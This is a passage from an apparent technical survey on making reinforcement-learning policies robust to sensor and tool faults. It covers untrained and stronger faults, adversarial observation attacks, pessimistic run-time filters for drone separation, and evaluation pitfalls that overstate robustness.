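A designer can raise sensor noise in equal steps, because a position error of 10 millimetres is twice as large as one of 5. Errors in text have no such scale. Deleting ten lines from a product description may change nothing, while deleting the word "not" from a refund policy reverses the policy.

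Small errors can do more harm than large ones. In the search experiment, agents adopted 68.0% of plausible wrong answers but only 12.6% of answers taken from an unrelated question, such as a number in place of a chancellor's name. With the corrupted calculator, they adopted 35.5% of results off by a factor of up to 2 and 24.5% of results off by more. A curriculum that moves from small errors to large ones could therefore begin with the faults that are hardest to detect.

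The type of error doesn't determine how severe a fault is. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) notes that the same error message can require different recoveries in different tasks. A designer can control how often faults occur, as NoisyAgent does for tools, but a 20% fault rate may be harmless if the faults affect only optional lookups and ruinous if they affect the final payment.

NoisyAgent's gap in success rates measures harm directly, but it depends on the agent as well as the noise. To compare faults on one scale, a designer could measure how much each lowers the success rate of a fixed reference model. The ranking could still change with a different model or set of tasks.

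## Robustness to faults that were not trained on, and its price

Many of the experiments so far tested policies on the kinds of fault they had trained on, but real faults can be stronger, last longer or be of a different kind. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) separate the conditions a policy trains under from those it is tested under. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward under the training conditions. The policy's robustness is the average reward it then collects under different conditions.

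### Three tests

For corrupted observations, the test conditions can differ from training in strength or in kind. This gives three tests of increasing difficulty:

1. **The trained fault at its trained strength.** The simulator uses the same operator and the same range of severities, with new random draws.
2. **The trained fault, made stronger.** The operator is the same, but its severity exceeds anything in training.
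3. **A different fault.** A policy trained on step noise meets a constant offset, for example, or a frozen sensor.

The table sorts some results from earlier sections by these tests.

| Test | Fault in the test | Trained with faults | Trained without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strength | One of four image streams missing while picking up a cube (Skand and colleagues) | 86% success | 17% success |
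| Stronger | Degraded Wi-Fi while balancing a pole (Purves and Liò) | 378 points | 92 points |
| Stronger | 95% of drone observations false (Zongo and colleagues) | About 5 near collisions | About 18 near collisions |
| Different | New runtime errors in tool calls (Zhou and colleagues) | 23.1 points lost | 31.5 points lost |

Training on faults gave better results than clean training in all four cases, but the resulting policy can still do worse than one that ignores the sensor. In the target task, an agent that ignores its reading and always answers 0 has a loss of 1. The agent trained with noise of variance 1 has a higher loss than that when the test noise has a variance above 3 or a constant offset exceeds about 1.7.

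### Stronger noise and constant offsets on a robot hand

*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* includes both harder tests. A robot hand with 22 joints holds two parts, such as a syringe and its plunger, and must fit them together without a second arm or a clamp. The policy receives the joint angles and a camera-based estimate of each part's position and direction 15 times a second. Training added new Gaussian noise to the positions at every step, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre on each axis, but no constant offsets.

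The researchers then measured, in simulation, how much reward the policy earned for bringing the parts together. With noise of 3 centimetres, performance stayed above 60% on the bottle and syringe tasks. Offsets did more harm, and on the syringe task large ones pushed the reward below that of a policy trained without any camera information.

The third task, fitting a cap on a marker, shows the difference in numbers.

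| Positions the policy receives | Reward |
|---|---|
| As in training | 1,280 |
| Noise of 3 cm | 964 |
| Training noise plus a constant offset of 3 cm | 671 |
| None (policy trained on joint angles alone) | 338 |

The stronger noise and the offset produce errors of similar size. Even if the offset applies to every axis, the mean squared error from the offset and the training noise together is 10 square centimetres per axis, compared with 9 for the stronger noise. However, a policy with memory can average out the noise, even at 3 centimetres, but not the offset.

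The researchers suspect that the policy's memory of past joint angles also contributes to its robustness. This would explain why it tolerated strong noise on tasks where the finger joint angles provide a lot of information about the parts. On the marker task, by contrast, the policy without camera information succeeded in only 11% of 500 simulated episodes, compared with 65% for the full policy.

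When a finger hides a part from the camera, the tracking error resembles neither noise nor an offset. The team measured this error separately by covering stationary objects to different degrees. Most of the tracker's valid estimates stayed within 1.5 centimetres of the uncovered position, but heavy covering could cause much larger errors or make the tracker lose the object. On the real hand, the software rejects implausible estimates and repeats the last accepted one for up to 120 camera frames (4 seconds). The policy can therefore receive frozen positions, which did not occur in training. It still assembled the parts in 48 of 60 real trials, but this count doesn't separate trials with frozen positions from the others.

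### Faults of another kind

The shape of an error also matters for policies trained without noise. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained four algorithms to balance a pole on a cart, then added several kinds of error to the observations. Step noise did little damage. A sudden offset that lasted for the rest of the episode caused steep drops in score, but one that lasted only two steps had little effect even when it was very large. Errors that rose and fell in a repeating triangular or sawtooth pattern quickly reduced scores to zero. Testing with step noise alone would have made these policies look much more robust than they were.

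Robustness sometimes carries over to faults that a method wasn't designed for. In the RobustRLlib benchmark, Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust and two standard methods on Hopper under separate faults in its observations, actions, physics and timing. Among the methods that learn by interacting with the simulator, ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an adversary that alters observations, scored highest under observation faults and also under altered motor commands. DR-SAC, which trains on randomized physics with accurate observations, scored highest under changed physics and also when commands took effect late.

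These rankings come from one simulated robot, and some of the differences may arise because the methods build on different standard algorithms, PPO and SAC. Testing a method on the fault of interest is therefore more informative than knowing what it was designed for.

In the benchmark's largest comparison, which covered 220 settings, the average lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the strongest. Those settings disturbed only the physics and the motor commands, so they provide only indirect evidence about observation faults.

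Faults can also do more damage together than separately. Chen and colleagues tested two of the strongest methods on Hopper with randomized friction, mass and motor strength, occasional pushes, noisy commands and delays of one or two steps. Both methods fell below half their normal scores, worse than under any single disturbance. Delay alone lowered the score by about two thirds, because the hopping robot falls over when it reacts late.

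The strengths of different kinds of fault are hard to compare, even when they can be measured in a common unit such as how much they change the pixels. In one test, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements had to fit a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring the images changed the pixels by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal, while a brightness change that altered them about seven times as much had almost no effect. Ranking these faults by pixel change would have led a designer to prepare for the less harmful one.

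A trial on a real robot exposes a policy to all of that robot's faults at once, at their actual strength. In *AutoMate*, Tang, Akinola and colleagues (2024) trained policies in simulation to fit pairs of small parts together with a robot arm. Policies that each specialized in one pair succeeded in 86.5% of 200 real trials across 20 pairs. A single policy for all 20 succeeded in 84.5%. In another 100 trials with five pairs, where the robot also had to find and grasp the parts using its camera, success rates were between 86% and 90%.

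These results are strong evidence that the policies tolerated the errors of that robot and camera. They don't show which errors mattered, or how much worse they could have become before the policies failed. A designer who plans to change the camera needs to know both, and can find out by adding faults one at a time.

### The price in clean performance

Preparing a policy for faults usually makes it perform worse when there are none. The noise-trained agent in the target task has a loss of 0.25 on exact readings, and Purves and Liò's policies lost up to 19 of 495 points without a network. How much worse a policy performs depends on how wide a range of conditions training covers. In a second set of cart-pole tests, Glossop and colleagues randomized the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart over three ranges, then measured the average error on the standard system.

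| Range of physics in training | Average error | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.092 |
| Narrow | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| Medium | 0.160 | 0.087 |
| Wide | 0.276 | 0.043 |

The narrow range improved the average slightly, but by much less than the spread across runs. The wide range made the average about 54% worse but halved the spread. The wide-range policy therefore performs worse on a typical run but more predictably, which can be worthwhile if a single bad run would destroy the robot. This experiment varied the physics, so the effect may differ in size for observation faults.

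A policy that trains under faults usually collects less reward during training than one that trains on clean observations, because its task is harder. This also affects how designers choose between algorithms. Zhao and colleagues criticize the common practice of comparing algorithms by their training reward. In their tests, which varied noise and physical settings, this practice led to the wrong choice of algorithm for new conditions.

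### When noise in training only hurts

The clearest negative result comes from the main cart-pole study. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP, an algorithm that trains against a group of adversaries, at several levels of step noise. They trained each policy for a million steps and tested it at every noise level. When the noise was in the observations, policies trained with any noise scored nearly zero. Policies trained without noise did better at every test level, even when the test noise matched what the other policies had trained on.

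A trade-off between clean and noisy performance can't explain this result, because the policies trained on clean observations performed well under observation noise. A good policy therefore existed, and training with noise failed to find it.

Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents could not learn the behaviour of the cart and of the noise at the same time. To check whether the agents had needed more practice, they extended PPO's training to two million steps, and the noise-trained policies still did worse. But this check used random forces on the pole instead of noisy observations, so longer training might still have helped with observation noise, as it did in the cylinder-assembly experiment.

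Four years later, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* cites this result as a reason to study how noise affects learning. Its proposed explanation is that a network that loses plasticity learns less from new data, so the errors in its early samples keep too much influence. Errors that average zero should cancel out over a long training run, but only if the network learns as much from late samples as from early ones.

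The researchers say they did not verify this mechanism directly, but they tested its prediction that methods that preserve plasticity should help more as noise increases. The growing advantage of restarts under observation noise, described earlier, fits that prediction. Under action noise, restarts still helped, but their advantage did not grow. The researchers consider runaway estimates of future reward, like those on the four-legged run, more dangerous than the gradual loss of plasticity.

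This explanation fits the cart-pole result only loosely. The later experiments used SAC, which stores old samples and keeps learning from them. The cart-pole policies that failed came from PPO and RAP, and PPO learns only from recent attempts, so early errors are less likely to persist. Noise also left the networks more plastic on the easiest of the later tasks, and balancing a pole is even easier than that task.

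In the later paper, SAC agents do worse as the noise level rises. The paper says it confirms that noise in training is more harmful than noise in use, but some of that drop comes from having to act on noisy observations, however well the agent has learned. Separating the two effects would require testing clean-trained agents under noise and noise-trained agents without it, as the cart-pole study did.

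Purves and Liò showed that an agent can learn to balance a pole despite faults in training. The cart-pole study therefore doesn't establish that observation noise is harmful in general, but it is a reason to compare every fault-trained policy with a clean-trained one.

### Faults chosen by an adversary

So far, chance has determined the errors. Someone who falsifies a satellite signal can choose them, and chosen errors can do much more damage than random ones of the same size. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, credit Zhang and colleagues with formulating this problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The true state s develops as usual, but an adversary ν decides what the policy sees. It may report any observation o within a fixed distance ε of the truth, so that

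|oᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i.

Training looks for the policy π with the best result against the most harmful adversary:

max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ],

where J is the expected discounted reward, as before.

Adversarial training alternates between training an adversary and training the policy. While the policy is fixed, choosing the false observations is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary receives the true state, its action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The algorithm then fixes the adversary and trains the policy against it. ATLA, one of the methods in RobustRLlib, works this way. ATLA-SA adds memory and a training-loss term that keeps the policy's decisions stable when its observations change slightly.

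If we could compute the inner minimum exactly for a finished policy, it would guarantee that no error within ε could push the expected reward below that value, whether the error was noise, an offset, a slow drift or something nobody had thought of. This is an advantage over training on random noise, which prepares a policy for one shape of error. In practice, a trained adversary may miss the most harmful errors, so a policy that survives it has passed a hard test but has no proven minimum. The guarantee also wouldn't cover errors larger than ε, which dead sensors, long delays and swapped identities often produce.

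### Why random faults are poor preparation

In the target task, suppose every reading is off by exactly 1, either upwards or downwards. If a coin flip decides the direction each time, the errors have variance 1 and the agent learns the same rules as before. An adversary that knows the target instead picks the direction that moves the agent's answer further away. For an agent that multiplies the average reading by k, with k between 0 and 1, the miss becomes

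(1 − k)|x| + k.

With a normally distributed target, the expected loss is about 1 − 0.40k(1 − k).

| Readings per trial | Rule learned from random errors | Loss under random errors | Loss under chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × reading | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 × average | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.99 × average | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Training on random errors taught the agent to rely on the average of its readings. With 99 readings, the agent is nearly perfect under random errors because they cancel out. The adversary moves all 99 readings in the same direction, so averaging does not remove the error, and the loss is as high as if the agent had no sensor.

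Longer training on random errors doesn't solve this problem. If each of 20 readings has a random error, equally likely to be up or down, any particular combination of directions appears about once in a million draws. The agent will rarely encounter the worst combination, so its average reward barely depends on it.

Preparing for an adversary can also make an agent discard useful information. If every error in the single-reading task has size 2, the best multiplier against a coin flip is 0.2, and the agent still gets some use from its sensor. Against an adversary, the best multiplier is 0. The agent then ignores the sensor, which protects it from false readings but gives it a loss of 1 even when the reading is exact. Among rules of this form, the best multiplier against an adversary is 0 whenever the designer sets ε above about 1.25.

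Training the adversary also takes time away from training the policy. For a walking humanoid, Chen and colleagues trained PPO for 1,500 rounds. With the same number of simulated steps, ATLA-PPO had 750 rounds for the policy and 750 for the adversary. Zongo and Wei mention instability as another drawback of learned adversaries. In the earlier drone study, Zongo and colleagues avoided this instability by calculating the false positions from a frozen value network.

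The measured benefits are mixed. In the cart-pole study, RARL trained against an adversary that pushed the pole, and RAP trained against adversaries that disturbed the motor commands. Neither was consistently much better than ordinary PPO. On a simulated drone, each did better than PPO against the kind of disturbance it had trained on. This suggests that training against an adversary limited to one kind of fault carries over poorly to other kinds.

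ATLA-SA-PPO's high score in RobustRLlib is more encouraging. But on Hopper the method trained with errors of up to 0.075, while the test attacks were limited to 0.02 and 0.05. If both use the same scale, the test attacks were weaker than those in training.

### Correcting observations at run time

A designer can also leave the policy unchanged and filter its inputs while it runs. The tracking software on the two-part robot hand has a simple filter that rejects positions that jump by more than 6 centimetres between frames. The agents described earlier that discard surprising sensor inputs use a learned filter.

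Zongo and Wei studied a filter that makes observations more pessimistic. They used the delivery-drone traffic from the earlier study and a policy trained only on accurate positions. In the new test, every reported position is a mixture of the truth and a false value,

o = (1 − R)s + Rξ,

where R sets the strength of the attack and ξ has the same limits for position and speed as in the earlier study, 60 metres in each coordinate and 2 metres per second. The adversary picks ξ to hide danger, by making drones look further apart and less likely to meet.

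The filter has no access to R, so the designer sets an assumed value, R_max. The filter then calculates the most dangerous traffic that fits the report by moving each pair of drones closer together and increasing their approach speed. At R_max = 0.7, this shortens the apparent distance between them by up to 84 metres. The researchers compared two ways of using the result.

**Filtering the action.** The policy receives the reported positions and proposes an action, which the filter checks against a safety score for each pair of drones:

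h = (distance² − 100²) + α × (relative position · relative velocity).

The second term is negative when the drones approach each other, and α sets its weight. An action is acceptable if h falls by no more than 20% in the next second. Suppose two drones are 200 metres apart and approach head-on at 10 metres per second. With α = 5 seconds, h is 20,000. If the drone holds its speed, h falls to 16,600, which is above the minimum of 16,000. If it speeds up by one increment of 2.57 metres per second, h falls to about 13,350, so the filter replaces that action.

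**Filtering the observation.** The policy receives the pessimistic positions in place of the reported ones, and the drone carries out whatever action it chooses.

Filtering the observations greatly reduced near collisions (within 100 metres), while filtering the actions made almost no difference to safety. The table gives the number of near collisions per episode over 100 episodes, with R_max = 0.7.

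| Strength of the attack, R | No filter | Filtered observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all attack strengths, the rate fell by 90%. Zongo and Wei attribute the difference between the two filters to how far ahead each one looks. The safety score covers only the next second, whereas the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. The observation filter lets the policy use that skill, which the action filter interrupts by overruling the policy's actions. The action filter has one advantage in that a safety case can include its formal condition, whereas the observation filter is only as safe as the policy behind it.

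Without an attack, near collisions rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode with the filter (first row of the table), which the researchers attribute to the filter's pessimism. Over 100 episodes, that is only two events versus eight. If the filter had no effect, ten independent events would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. Pessimistic positions also make drones slow down earlier and more often, and the study didn't measure the resulting delays.

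The filter's performance depends heavily on R_max. With R_max = 0.1, the filter gave little protection against attacks of strength 0.25 or more, and with R_max = 1, it caused false alarms when the attack was weak. With R_max = 0.7, it still worked against an attack of strength 1, which was stronger than it was set up for.

Part of this success probably comes from how closely the filter matches the attack. The adversary moves the reported positions apart, and the filter moves them back together. For a single pair of drones and an attack of strength 0.7, the two shifts can cancel exactly, so the policy receives the true positions. A different attack could make distant drones look close, and the filter would add to that error. The filter also relies on accurate headings, and an attacker who falsified them might make a head-on approach look like a crossing.

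A filter is easier to change than an adversarially trained agent. An operator could raise R_max among tall buildings, where satellite signals are poor, and lower it elsewhere without retraining. The two drone studies don't show which approach is safer, because the earlier one replaced whole observations at random steps, while the later one distorted every observation. Zongo and Wei expect the approaches to complement each other but did not test them together.

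### Tests that flatter a policy

It is an easy mistake to test a policy with the same corruption code used to train it. Suppose that code has the bug mentioned earlier and draws a sensor's bias at every step instead of once per episode. The policy learns to average the errors away and passes the test, but fails on a real sensor with a lasting bias. New random draws don't reveal the bug, because they come from the same faulty code. Testing with separately written corruption code, or with errors recorded from a real sensor, might reveal it.

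A policy can also look robust because the test leaves out the right comparison. In the syringe task, only the comparison with a policy that had no camera information showed that large offsets made the camera harmful. In RobustRLlib, methods that learn from recorded data with a generative model scored 9.8 points above the average standard method but only 2.5 points above the algorithm they were built on, so about three quarters of the apparent gain came from starting with a good algorithm.

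The way a study scores failures also affects how robust a controller appears. Glossop and colleagues divide the reward in each episode by the number of steps it lasted. A controller that earns 0.9 per step but loses the pole after 50 steps therefore scores higher than one that earns 0.8 per step for all 250, even though their total rewards are 45 and 200. The two-part assembly study leaves out simulated episodes that end within half a second of the warm-up, on the grounds that the hand started in a bad position. If strong noise made the hand drop a part immediately, this rule would exclude that failure too.

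An agent can score highly on its task while causing damage that the reward doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open a drawer under changed physics and delays. Two methods opened it in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR-PPO, which trains with a limit on joint strain, stayed within that limit in 84% of episodes, while PPO with randomized physics exceeded it in every episode.

When an adversary chooses the faults, the attack has to be tailored to the policy under test. An adversary trained against one policy exploits that policy's weaknesses and may be harmless to another. A designer who adds a filter should retrain the adversary with the filter in place, since it may find errors that the filter makes worse.

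A held-out fault is no longer held out once the designer acts on the test result. If a policy fails with a frozen sensor and the designer adds frozen sensors to training, the next frozen-sensor test measures robustness to a trained fault. To test how the policy handles faults it wasn't trained on, the designer then needs a different fault, ideally one that a colleague chooses and keeps secret until training is over.
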